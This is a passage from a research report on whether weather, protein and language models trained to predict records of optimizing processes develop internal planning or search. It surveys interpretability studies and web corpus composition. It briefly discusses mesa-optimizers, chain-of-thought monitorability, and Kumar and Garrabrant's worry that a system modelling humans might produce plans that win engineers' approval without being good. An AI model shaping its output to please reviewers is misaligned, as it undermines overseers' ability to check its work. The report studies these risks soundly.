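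The accuracy of the strength forecasts surprised scientists. A hurricane's strength depends on conditions near its core, so forecasters had relied on specialized models with very fine grids. The new model's grid squares are 28 km wide, about 100 times coarser by Google DeepMind's count, and nobody yet fully understands why that is enough. Perhaps the large-scale weather around a storm predicts its strength so well that the model doesn't need to represent the core in detail, much as a network can predict orbits without representing the force of gravity.

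### Inside a weather model

Most research on the insides of weather models has used GraphCast, an older and smaller Google DeepMind model. GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and stores 512 numbers at each one. It reads two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, updates the numbers in 16 layers, and outputs the state six hours after the second.

GraphCast is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre makes such reconstructions by adjusting a simulated atmosphere until it fits the available observations, so an optimizer helped produce these records. But GraphCast receives the finished reconstruction as both input and target, so repeating the fitting would not obviously improve its predictions.

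*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examined GraphCast with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express the 512 numbers at each point as a sum of a few *features*, which are directions in activation space. The autoencoder had 4,096 features and could use at most 32 at a time. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01. The F1 score accounts for both missed storms and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

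They then changed this feature while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. The predicted storm grew stronger when they increased the feature and weaker when they decreased it. The hurricane kept roughly to its path and died out over land, except at the largest increase, 50%, which produced a runaway storm. The winds also stayed in balance with the pressure around the eye, as they must in a real hurricane. A feature that only labelled storms would not have had these effects, though later layers may have repaired some of the damage from the change.

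Two other features follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast has no data on ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the weather, which would be something like inner estimation. However, GraphCast also receives the time of year and the location of each point, and sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons. A feature that combined the date with the latitude could therefore follow the ice fairly well without inferring it from the weather. A year with unusually little ice would better test whether GraphCast makes that inference.

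Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested which features GraphCast's forecasts depend on. One of the most important had no physical meaning. It was active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather, even when the experimenters rotated the whole atmosphere by 90 degrees. Removing it raised the error of a standard two-day pressure-pattern forecast by 19%. The feature may help GraphCast move information around its mesh, but a preliminary test found almost no effect.

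Other features matched known causes of hurricanes, and GraphCast's storm forecasts depend on the two that Gu and Last tested. One is active where warm air is rising strongly, and the other where low-level winds rotate. In seven rapidly strengthening storms, Gu and Last reduced each feature to its usual level on storm-free days. The predicted fall in central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the first feature and 3.0 for the second, compared with less than 0.1 for unrelated features that were active about as often.

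The same experiment gives less support to the claim that strengthening the features corrects GraphCast's underprediction of such storms. Increasing the rising-air feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when the experimenters chose the best increase for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the increase using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the unaltered forecast. The rotation feature lowered it to 2.5, but simply adding GraphCast's average error on the other storms to its forecast gave 2.3.

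### Refinement from layer to layer

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) studied how a forecast develops inside GraphCast and two transformer-based models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. They converted the activations after each layer into a weather map, training a simple linear translation for every layer to put its activations in the form the model's final stage requires. In all three models the forecast improved with each layer. Early layers mostly changed large-scale patterns, and later ones filled in smaller details.

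This resembles the small networks that fitted a rule to linear systems by improving their forecasts layer by layer, which were probably optimizing. But a network could also improve its forecast gradually in other ways, such as simulating six hours of weather in small steps or correcting a rough statistical guess. The translations also complicate the comparison, because each one learned to produce the final activations and so may do some of the forecasting itself.

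A study of 205 cyclones gives weak evidence that GraphCast moves storms forward in time from layer to layer. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the feature in each layer that best matched the cyclones' current positions, then compared it with their positions six hours later. In the first seven layers, these features matched the current positions at least as well as the later ones. From the eighth layer on, they matched the later positions better. A simulation that moved each storm along would produce this pattern, but any network that turns the current weather into the weather six hours later has to make the change somewhere.

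None of these studies found a model comparing candidate forecasts, but none looked for this. Their findings fit the idea that a model can predict drifting matter by simulating its motion, without such comparisons.

### Predicting proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The proteins in living things belong to lineages that survived, so a database of them is a huge collection of outcome records. It shows what natural selection kept, but not the variants it eliminated or the order of the changes.

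Many protein models learn by *masked prediction*. Software hides some of the letters in a sequence, and the model assigns probabilities to the 20 amino acids at each hidden position. The model can use the letters on both sides of that position, unlike a model that reads from left to right.

Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, which helps the predictor. Suppose positions 10 and 50 touch, and the protein needs a positive charge at one and a negative charge at the other. In half of a family of related proteins, position 10 has lysine, which is positive, and position 50 has glutamate, which is negative. In the other half, the two are swapped. A model that ignores position 50 has to give each possibility at position 10 a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that has learned the pairing can predict position 10 from position 50 with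 zero loss.

To learn the pairing, the model needs only a table of which letters occur together. It doesn't need to represent electric charge or simulate the mutations that led to either version. The table also captures pairings that selection didn't cause. If two changes happened by chance in a common ancestor, its descendants will tend to share both, so a predictor that treated every pairing as a product of selection would make the mistake Gould and Lewontin warned biologists about.

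### How ESM-2 predicts contacts

ESM-2 is a protein model trained by masked prediction. Its activations contain enough information for an add-on network to predict how a protein folds. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, considered three possible explanations: ESM-2 has learned the physics of folding, it stores separate statistics for each protein family, or it stores statistics for pairs of short fragments, which different families can share.

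Zhang and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that ESM-2 works from physics. First, it predicts structure better for proteins that have many close relatives in its training data, which shouldn't matter if it did. Second, the system built on ESM-2 makes mistakes on shortened proteins, which cells sometimes assemble with part of the chain missing. One version of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the protein's helices. Those helices would have covered a patch of water-repelling amino acids, so the remaining chain is unlikely to hold its old shape. The system nevertheless predicted almost exactly that shape, with the patch exposed. It made similar errors on many of the 18 shortened proteins that Zhang and colleagues tested. AlphaFold2, which works from a set of related sequences, made the same mistake.

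To extract the statistics that ESM-2 had learned, they devised a test called the *categorical Jacobian*. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output of a function responds to each input. Usually one calculates it from tiny changes to the inputs, but ESM-2 responded too weakly to those, so the experimenters changed whole letters. The test has three steps:

1. Replace one amino acid in the sequence with each of the 20 kinds in turn.
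2. After each replacement, record how much ESM-2's score changes for every amino acid at every position.
3. Repeat this for all positions, then condense the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one measure of how strongly they affect each other.

For a protein of 100 amino acids, the test makes 2,000 replacements and records 2,000 score changes for each, or four million numbers in total. In the example with opposite charges, replacing lysine with glutamate at position 10 would raise the score for lysine at position 50. A strong effect of this kind suggests that the two positions touch.

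Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 1,431 proteins. On average, 80% of the strongest pairs touched in the known structures, compared with 67% for a much simpler statistical model fitted to one protein family at a time and 87% for an add-on to ESM-2 trained on known contacts. The effects in ESM-2 resembled the simpler model's more closely as ESM-2 got larger, up to about 150 million parameters, after which the resemblance levelled off.

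Another experiment distinguished between the two remaining possibilities. The experimenters hid an entire protein except for two fragments of 11 amino acids that touch when it folds, then gradually revealed more. If ESM-2 had to recognize the whole family to predict the contact, amino acids from anywhere in the protein should have helped about equally. Instead, those next to the fragments helped two and a half to three times as much as randomly chosen ones. The prediction often improved abruptly. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 did not predict the contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed on the outer side of each fragment, but predicted it completely with 14.

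Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 looks up stored pairs of fragments. Their evidence comes from changing inputs and observing outputs, so it doesn't identify the internal steps. But one would expect a sudden jump if the model had to recognize a fragment before it could use the statistics stored for it. Choosing the stored pair that fits the visible letters is at most a mild form of inner estimation, like picking the memorized Markov chain that fits a sequence.

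### Whether protein models compute selection

Selection acts on a whole population over time, and a single sequence shows very little of it. In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested models on an easier problem than inferring selection, which was to work out how a set of proteins are related. They distinguish *evolutionary modelling*, which predicts likely amino acids, from *evolutionary reasoning*, which infers the family tree that produced a set of sequences.

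Their test turns each protein into a list of numbers taken from a model's activations, measures the distances between the lists, and joins the closest proteins into a tree. It then counts the branches that differ from a reference tree. None of the standard protein models, the largest of which had 6.4 billion parameters, did better than *Hamming distance*, the number of positions where two sequences differ. Ektefaie and colleagues' own model had only 24 million parameters, but it read many proteins together and learned directly from the distances between them. It built better trees than the standard models, though traditional tree-building software was still more accurate.

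The result supports the title's wording about "standard usage". The standard models process one protein at a time, so training never rewarded them for comparing relatives. They might also contain information about ancestry that simple distances miss. Inferring a family tree isn't the same as computing selection, because a model could reconstruct every branch without computing why one variant did better than another.

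Better evidence on selection comes from researchers who use such models to simulate evolution. Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*, review this work. Its most common model gives a sequence $s$ of length $L$ the score

$$\phi(s) = \log P(s) = \sum_{i} h_i(s_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(s_i, s_j)$$

up to a constant. The first sum covers how common each amino acid is at its position, and the second covers the pairings. Proteins that resemble survivors score highly, so the score serves as a rough measure of fitness, although the relationship isn't always simple.

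The learned model only provides scores, so to simulate evolution, researchers add a procedure that proposes random mutations and tends to keep those with better scores. If one mutation raises $\phi$ by 1 and another lowers it by 3, a common rule accepts the first every time and the second about 5% of the time, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$.

The formula also has the same form as the energy of a spin glass with the sign reversed. If physicists repeatedly recorded the spins of a magnetic material at a fixed temperature high enough to keep the spins from getting stuck, a masked predictor would have to learn the same kind of table of pairings. It therefore makes little difference for this type of predictor whether selection or heat produced the patterns.

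There is no good evidence that protein models compute anything like selection. This is unsurprising, because the pairing statistics let a model predict proteins without simulating their evolution, just as a formula can predict a sex ratio without simulating the generations it took to evolve. GraphCast appears to model change over time in more detail than ESM-2 does, which is the opposite of what the claim suggests. This is probably because weather records include the intermediate steps, while protein records include only the results.

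### Planning a rhyme

A text that describes cooling coffee is a record of an inert process, but it also records the behaviour of the person who wrote it. Poetry is an especially clear case because poets often pick a rhyme first and then write a line that leads up to it. A model that predicts poetry might benefit from doing the same.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount the experiment in *What's the plan?* (2026). Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the model's activations already contained features for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features,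 the model more often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model could end the line with that word even though it didn't rhyme.

Later papers split this into two parts. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also changes the words in between to fit the later word. The distinction matters because a probe can often predict later words even when the model isn't planning. When a model lists even numbers, for example, an experimenter could read from its activations that 8 will follow 6, but the 8 has no effect on the 6.

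The study of Claude tested only a few examples, on a model whose weights are private and which had a great deal of further training after its prediction training. Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For nearly all of them, they tested both the *base model*, which has had only prediction training, and a version that developers had trained further to follow instructions. To change a planned rhyme, they averaged a model's activations at the ends of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activations while it read a new line ending in an "-ick" word. In most cases, the second line then rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model's second lines normally rhymed with the first.

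The experimenters also tested whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme. One model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They removed "trick", hid the first line, and let the model fill in the gap. If the model had built the line around its rhyme, an "-ick" word should be likely even without a first line to rhyme with. Every model, including the base models, produced the original rhyme more often than chance. This is good evidence that prediction training alone can produce some backward planning.

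### Looking ahead or looking back

A model might instead look back at "brick" when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for this in three families of open models. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more accurately in larger models. But when they patched the activations there, only Gemma-3-27B, the 27-billion-parameter version of a Google model, changed its rhyme to match. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout the second, and the information the probes found at their line breaks had almost no effect.

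This fits Maar and colleagues' finding that changing activations at the last word of the first line worked in every model, while changing them at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. The effect at the last word is weaker evidence of a plan, because the change may simply make the model process "brick" as if it were "pain". Any model in which the sound of the first line influences the second would show that effect.

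Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in couplets written by instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The model usually identified the end of the line only when it was close, then retrieved the sound it had to match from earlier text.

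The results may disagree because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while they measured how well the line suited that rhyme, so the push could have hidden a small benefit from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line. Their test is more sensitive, but it could also detect a weak tendency to use words that go with a rhyme, which is much less than composing a line around it.

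### Why grammar rewards looking ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a distance of one word. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and its activations already contained features for words such as "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

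The best prediction of "a" or "an" requires taking into account which nouns are likely to follow. Suppose the context leaves a 70% chance of "accountant", 10% of "auditor" and 20% of "bookkeeper". The first two begin with a vowel, so the probability of "an" is 80%. A model that relied on how often "an" follows such openings might assign it 20%. When the next word is "an", the first model loses 0.3 bits and the second loses 2.3.

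This calculation doesn't require an optimizer. A note about the coffee from the start of this report might read: "It cooled 10 degrees in the first ten minutes, followed by an 8-degree drop in the next ten." To predict "an" instead of "a", a model has to estimate the size of the drop before it reaches the number. As with the taxi's random walks, the order of the record is enough to reward looking ahead.

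Rhyme is better evidence for the claim because poets select words to fit a sound, but these experiments don't show that the models search. Modelled search would require a model to represent several possible rhymes, score each one by how well a line could lead to it, and compare the scores. Suppressing "rabbit" revealed that "habit" was available as a replacement, which suggests that the model represents more than one candidate, but the experiments don't show that it scores or compares them.

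### The effect of later training

Language models have also become better at reasoning without writing down their steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This suggests that prediction matters, but better pretraining can mean a larger network, more computation, more text or a different selection of text. Even if the text were responsible, the improvement could come from proofs, computer code, chess games or tables of temperatures. An experiment would have to vary the records and keep everything else the same to find out which ones caused it.

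The main confound in models trained beyond pretraining is *reinforcement learning*. In this stage, a model writes a whole response, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model's early words now affect its later ones, and all of them affect its score.

In prediction training, a model always continues from the correct text, even after a mistake. Suppose it gives "a" a high probability where the text has "an accountant". It is penalized for that word, but it then predicts the noun from the correct "an". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a". It can write "a accountant", which is ungrammatical, or switch to a noun that fits "a" but may be wrong. Either may lower its score, so training now penalizes the early word for the problem it causes later. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models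 to plan. The pressure could be much greater in a long task that is scored only at the end.

A base model that represents "rabbit" in advance is forecasting how the couplet will continue. If developers have trained a model by rewarding good poems, the same representation might help it get a better score, which is closer to having a goal of its own. The rhyme experiments can't distinguish these cases, because both would produce a line that leads up to "rabbit".

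Comparing base models with tuned ones removes part of the confound. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models, so reinforcement learning can't be necessary for it. Tuned models generally scored higher, but they also rhymed more reliably, and the two abilities rise together in these tests. Tuning could therefore have raised the scores by making models more likely to treat the prompt as a request for a poem. Instruction tuning also often includes imitation of good answers, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning may also have influenced recent base models indirectly, because the internet now contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote.

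A base model learns from every kind of record at once. Comparing it with GraphCast or ESM-2 does little to separate the effects of each kind, because the three models differ in design, size and training objective as well as in their data. Researchers also looked for different things in each model: storms in GraphCast, contacts between amino acids in ESM-2, and planned words in the base model.

The "a" or "an" test could compare the two kinds of process within a single model. An experimenter could write sentences in which the article depends on a temperature and matching ones in which it depends on the winning bid in an auction, with the numbers equally easy to predict from the context. If the model planned ahead only for the bids, that would be surprising evidence for the claim. If it planned equally well for both, the ability would not depend on the kind of process described, but it could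 still have come from either kind of record. To find out which, someone would have to train two base models from scratch, one of them without the records of optimizers.

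## How much observational text records optimizing processes

No published survey appears to label training text by the kind of process it reports. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens of web text by topic, format, complexity and quality. A similar system, *propella-1* (2026), has a "content type" label, but it covers a text's structure and purpose, so a table of temperatures and a table of auction prices would both count as data for looking things up.

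The closest survey, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026), covers storytelling. It scored 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. The scores that seem relevant, such as how central a character's reasoning and motives are to the passage, measure how much a passage shows of somebody's mind rather than whether it records an optimizing process. "Lot 27 sold for £640" would probably score near the bottom, even though four bidders competing for the desk set that price, while an invented general who broods over a map would score highly. The sample also deliberately includes a higher proportion of narrative passages than the web does, so its averages can't show how common anything is.

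Estimates of the share therefore have to start from surveys of topic and format.

### Twenty-four topics and twenty-four formats

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these surveys. The researchers took 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed junk and duplicates, leaving 200 billion. Their system, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A page's format reflects its style, purpose and origin. For example, a research paper about language models has the topic "science and technology" and the format "academic writing".

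A large language model labelled a sample of pages by topic and format, and a much smaller model was trained to imitate it and then labelled the rest. On pages that the large model labelled with fairly high confidence, the two models' labels matched 93.5% of the time for topic and 91.8% for format.

Entertainment is the largest topic, with 8.1% of tokens. Politics has 7.9%, finance and business 7.5%, and sports and fitness 7.3%. Science and technology, which includes mathematics, biology and engineering, has only 4.1%, and games have 3.0%. Among formats, personal blogs account for 22.9%, product pages for 11.5% and news articles for 9.0%. Academic writing accounts for 2.7%, and structured data, such as tables and datasheets, accounts for 2.1%.

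Two other teams applied the same labels to different collections. Ruangtanusak, Rungseesiripak and colleagues (2025), in *DoTA-RAG*, labelled 15 million documents from FineWeb, another cleaned collection of web pages. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, labelled web text that they had filtered with their own system.

| | Wettig and colleagues | FineWeb sample | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
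| Unit counted | Tokens | Documents | Documents |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

The two topics barely change between collections, but the share of news articles varies by a factor of more than three. Counting documents instead of tokens gives more weight to short pages, which may explain part of this, but filtering probably explains more. The last stage of FLUX keeps about 27% of the tokens that reach it and selects for pages that resemble exam questions or good answers to questions, so encyclopedic articles and tutorials make up 29% of the result. Topics can also shift, as in the same team's earlier system, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), where home and hobbies came second and education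 third.

The share of such text also depends on the language. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 17 billion words of web text in seven South Slavic languages. News was the most common type of text in all seven, and sport was the most common news topic in most of them. In Macedonian, news makes up more than 70% of texts and sport makes up a fifth of the news, so about one text in seven is sports news.

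### Why topic is a poor guide

How much of the English corpus is sports news? If topic and format were independent, the share would be

$$9.0\% \times 7.3\% \approx 0.7\%$$

or about 1.3 billion of the 200 billion tokens. Independence is a reasonable first guess. On a scale where 0 means that topic and format tell you nothing about each other and 1 means that each determines the other, Wettig and colleagues measured 0.10.

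That figure is an average over all the pairs, but newspapers have whole sections for sport, so the true share is probably higher than 0.7%. If sport made up a fifth of English news, as it does of Macedonian news, the share would be 1.8%. The same multiplication for the FineWeb sample, where 7.6% of documents are about sports, gives 1.3%.

Product pages make up 11.5% of the corpus, so if topic and format were independent, sports product pages would make up 0.8%, slightly more than sports news. WebOrganizer's definition of sports and fitness includes equipment, so a page that sells running shoes has the same topic as a match report, though it records no match.

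Other topics are just as mixed. A health page may report a blood test, or it may report that the sickle-cell gene is common where malaria is, which is a result of natural selection. A page of structured data could be a league table or a tide table. Each page also gets only one topic and one format, even if it is a local newspaper's page about a flood, the council's response and the price of sandbags.

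Johnson and colleagues measured this problem for their storytelling scores. They compared the spread of scores within each category to the spread across the whole corpus, where a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. The ratio was 0.92 for topics and 0.89 for formats. Technical documentation was fairly uniform, at 0.31, but creative writing was as varied as the corpus. Nobody has made the same measurement for the kind of process a passage reports. If the result were similar, knowing a page's topic would help only a little in predicting which kind of process it reports.

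### A rule for labelling passages

A better survey would label passages instead of pages. Three questions are enough for a workable rule:

1. Does the passage report something that its author, or the author's source, observed? Instructions, opinions, advertisements and fiction drop out here.
2. Did selection or choice settle the thing reported? The writer's own choice of what to measure and mention doesn't count, because every text involves that choice.
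3. If so, does the passage give an outcome, the optimizer's behaviour, or a learning history?

The table applies the rule to ten invented passages.

| Passage | Observation? | Settled by selection or choice? | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The river stood at 2.4 m at dawn and 2.9 m at noon." | Yes | No | Inert |
| "Rovers won 2–1." | Yes | Yes | Outcome |
| "The council voted 7–4 to close the pool." | Yes | Yes | Outcome |
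| "Shares in the brewer closed at 412p." | Yes | Probably | Outcome |
| "In the sooty woods nearly all the moths were dark." | Yes | Yes | Outcome |
| "She turned left at the church, saw the queue and went back along the canal." | Yes | Yes | Behaviour |
| "Two prototypes tore at the seam. We doubled the stitching, and the third held." | Yes | Yes | Learning history |
| "Ice brought down a power line, and the operator rerouted the supply." | Yes | Only the second half | Inert, then behaviour |
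| "Fasting blood glucose: 5.2 mmol/L." | Yes | Borderline | Unclear |
| "These trail shoes grip on wet rock and come in six colours." | No | | |

The blood test is borderline because the body uses insulin to hold glucose near a set level, much as a thermostat holds a temperature. The share price is marked only "probably" because traders who bid at random can produce much the same price as careful ones.

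The seventh passage could come from an engineering report or a blog about making rucksacks. It is a two-sentence learning history, with a failure, a change and a success. Such passages may be fairly common, because people like to write about how they got something to work. Unlike the dark-room agent's logs, they usually leave out most of the attempts.

A passage can be labelled "optimizing" even if search wouldn't help a model predict it. A model can forecast the Rovers match from the teams' past results and guess the moths' colour from the soot, and the rule doesn't test for such shortcuts. A fourth question could be whether the text before the result contains enough detail to work the result out. Most outcome records on the web would not meet that condition.

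To apply the rule on a large scale, researchers could follow Johnson and colleagues, who labelled about 400 passages by hand, checked a language model's labels against these, had the model label 25,000 more, and trained small classifiers on the result. Human annotators would probably disagree most over the second question, because it depends on how much deliberation counts as a choice.

### A rough estimate

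Without such a survey, one can only guess what share of each format reports observations and then add up the results. The token shares in the table below come from Wettig and colleagues, but the percentages in the third column are guesses.

| Formats | Share of tokens | Guess: how much reports observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles and organizations' news | 12.4% | 50–80% | 6.2–9.9% |
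| Blogs, comments, reviews and other nonfiction | 39.7% | 15–40% | 6.0–15.9% |
| Reference articles, academic writing, transcripts, structured data | 10.9% | 30–60% | 3.3–6.5% |
| Everything else, such as product pages, listings and tutorials | 37.0% | 0–10% | 0–3.7% |
| Total | 100% | | about 15–36% |

Johnson and colleagues' event counts offer a loose check on how much text is observational. They counted an event only if the text presented it as having happened, which excluded plans, hypotheticals and things that did not occur. Only 35% of their three-sentence passages contained two or more events, even though their sample favoured narratives. The share of observational text could be higher, because a single thermometer reading is enough for an observation. Their count also includes events in fiction.

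If any human choice counts as an optimizing process, a reasonable guess is that between half and four fifths of observational text records one. Politics, finance, sports, entertainment, crime and games, where most reported events result from people's decisions, make up 37% of tokens. Science, health and industry make up 12%, and some of that text also concerns selection. By this loose definition, records of optimizing processes would be about 8% to 29% of all the web text in the corpus.

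But the loose reading counts even "I went to Leeds on Tuesday" as a record of an optimizing process. A stricter one would count only passages in which several candidates plainly competed: matches, auctions, votes, designs engineers tested against each other, and evolved traits. Such passages might make up a tenth to a third of observational text, or about 2% to 12% of the corpus. Choosing between the two readings changes the estimate about as much as all the guesses in the table do, so a more careful survey would have to settle the definition first.

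Records that have no shortcut and enough detail to work from matter most for modelled search, and they are much rarer. Lists of chess moves would mostly fall under the topic "games" and the format "structured data". If topic and format were independent, that combination would make up 0.06% of the tokens, and most of that would probably be lists of video-game items, betting odds and high scores.

All of these figures describe cleaned English web pages. Developers also train on code, books and scientific papers, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish the proportions. The web is also changing, and machine-made text can report events that never happened, such as an invented match, so it doesn't always record a real process. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues reviewed the largest sites in their collection and removed those that mostly published machine-made text or had severe encoding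 errors. In some of the languages, these sites had supplied 15% of the texts in the 2024 crawl, compared with 1% in crawls from 2021 and 2022.

### Tokens and the loss that training can still reduce

How strongly each kind of text shapes a network depends on how much the network could still reduce its loss on that text, so even a perfect count of tokens would not measure it. A million fair coin tosses add a million bits of loss, but no amount of training will reduce that.

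Let $w_k$ be a category's share of tokens, $L_k$ the network's average loss on them, and $L_k^*$ the lowest average loss that the network could reach on them with further training. The category's share of the reducible loss is then

$$\frac{w_k\,(L_k - L_k^*)}{\sum_j w_j\,(L_j - L_j^*)}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Share of tokens | Reducible loss per token | Share of reducible loss |
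|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 0.1% | 1.0 bits | 2% |
| Reports of results and prices | 5% | 0.02 bits | 2% |
| Everything else | 94.9% | 0.05 bits | 96% |

The reports have fifty times as many tokens as the chess moves, but the two categories have the same share of the reducible loss. A gap this large is plausible. In the earlier calculation, knowing the players' ratings saved about 0.2 bits per chess result. The result is new information only once in a 400-token match report, so the saving averages 0.0005 bits per token. The rest of the report is ordinary sentences, which a network can learn from text on any topic. In a list of chess moves, by contrast, nearly every token depends on a decision.

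The shares also change during training. At first a network gains most from learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, which are much the same in a report on a river and a report on a football match. Once it has learned them, difficult tokens make up more of the remaining loss. A kind of record that hardly affects a small network could therefore noticeably affect a large one trained on the same text. Capacity also matters, because if a network has too few layers to look ahead in chess, moves that require looking ahead add nothing to its reducible loss.

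Nobody seems to have measured how much of the reducible loss comes from records of optimizers. The closest evidence concerns test scores. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of text to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the predicted best mixture was 26.3% science and technology and 0.1% sports. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it was 2.3% science and technology and 12.3% sports. The corpus itself is 4.1% science and technology and 7.3% sports.

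A topic's usefulness can differ greatly from its share of tokens, and it depends on the task. These mixtures are approximate. Wettig and colleagues capped each topic at 6.5 times its original share, and science came close to that cap for MMLU, so its best share may be higher still. They also warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. The mixtures don't show whether sports text helped with HellaSwag because it describes contests or because it describes people moving around.

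### Leaving the data out

If records of optimizers pushed predictors toward dangerous forms of inner optimization, developers could try to leave those records out of training. Existing proposals have the related aim of avoiding modelling humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged caution about designs for advanced AI that rely on models of humans, and asked for more work on designs that don't.

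One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for caution about human models is that they can make an AI system's output harder to check. Suppose a system designs public transport for a new city, and engineers first review its plans for some imaginary cities. If the system has no model of humans, a plan that looks good to the engineers is probably good. If it does, the plan may look good because the system predicted what engineers approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a system that models humans might contain agents nobody intended, a concern similar to one in the "human modeling" passage on mesa-optimizers from the same year.

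In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned this into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would examine its internals to make sure it wasn't modelling anything outside those fields. Such a model might design a better battery, but it would be of little use for managing a company or negotiating a contract.

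It would also have far less text to learn from. Science and technology make up about 8 billion of the 200 billion tokens in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, and they used 29 billion to train each of their small, 1.4-billion-parameter test models. A developer could add simulations and generated problems, as the plan's focus on abstract problems suggests, but the training data would still lack most of what people have written about how the world works.

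Much of what remained would still record optimizers. Biologists describe organisms shaped by natural selection, engineers report designs that passed their tests, computer scientists publish the results of search programs, and mathematicians publish proofs that worked. Protein databases would also remain.

Removing all optimizers from the data, not just humans, would require cutting all of this and keeping the tide tables, orbits and cooling curves. Training on those records would still reward inner estimation, and training on any that list an endpoint first could also produce something like the taxi network's goal compass.

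Developers already change the mix of records without meaning to. One common filter, FineWeb-Edu, keeps the pages that a classifier rates as most educational. Wettig and colleagues found that it cuts sports from 7.3% of tokens to 1.5%, games from 3.0% to 0.6% and entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. It raises science from 4.1% to 15.8% and politics slightly, to 8.5%. Another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, raises politics to 12.4% and games to 4.7%.

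FineWeb-Edu improved the test model's MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3% and lowered its HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, raising its loss by 0.28 bits per token. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the filter's mixture of topics and formats and chose pages at random within it, the loss rose by 0.09 bits. Cutting most of the sports, games and entertainment therefore raised the loss fairly little, and most of the increase came from which pages the filter chose within each category.

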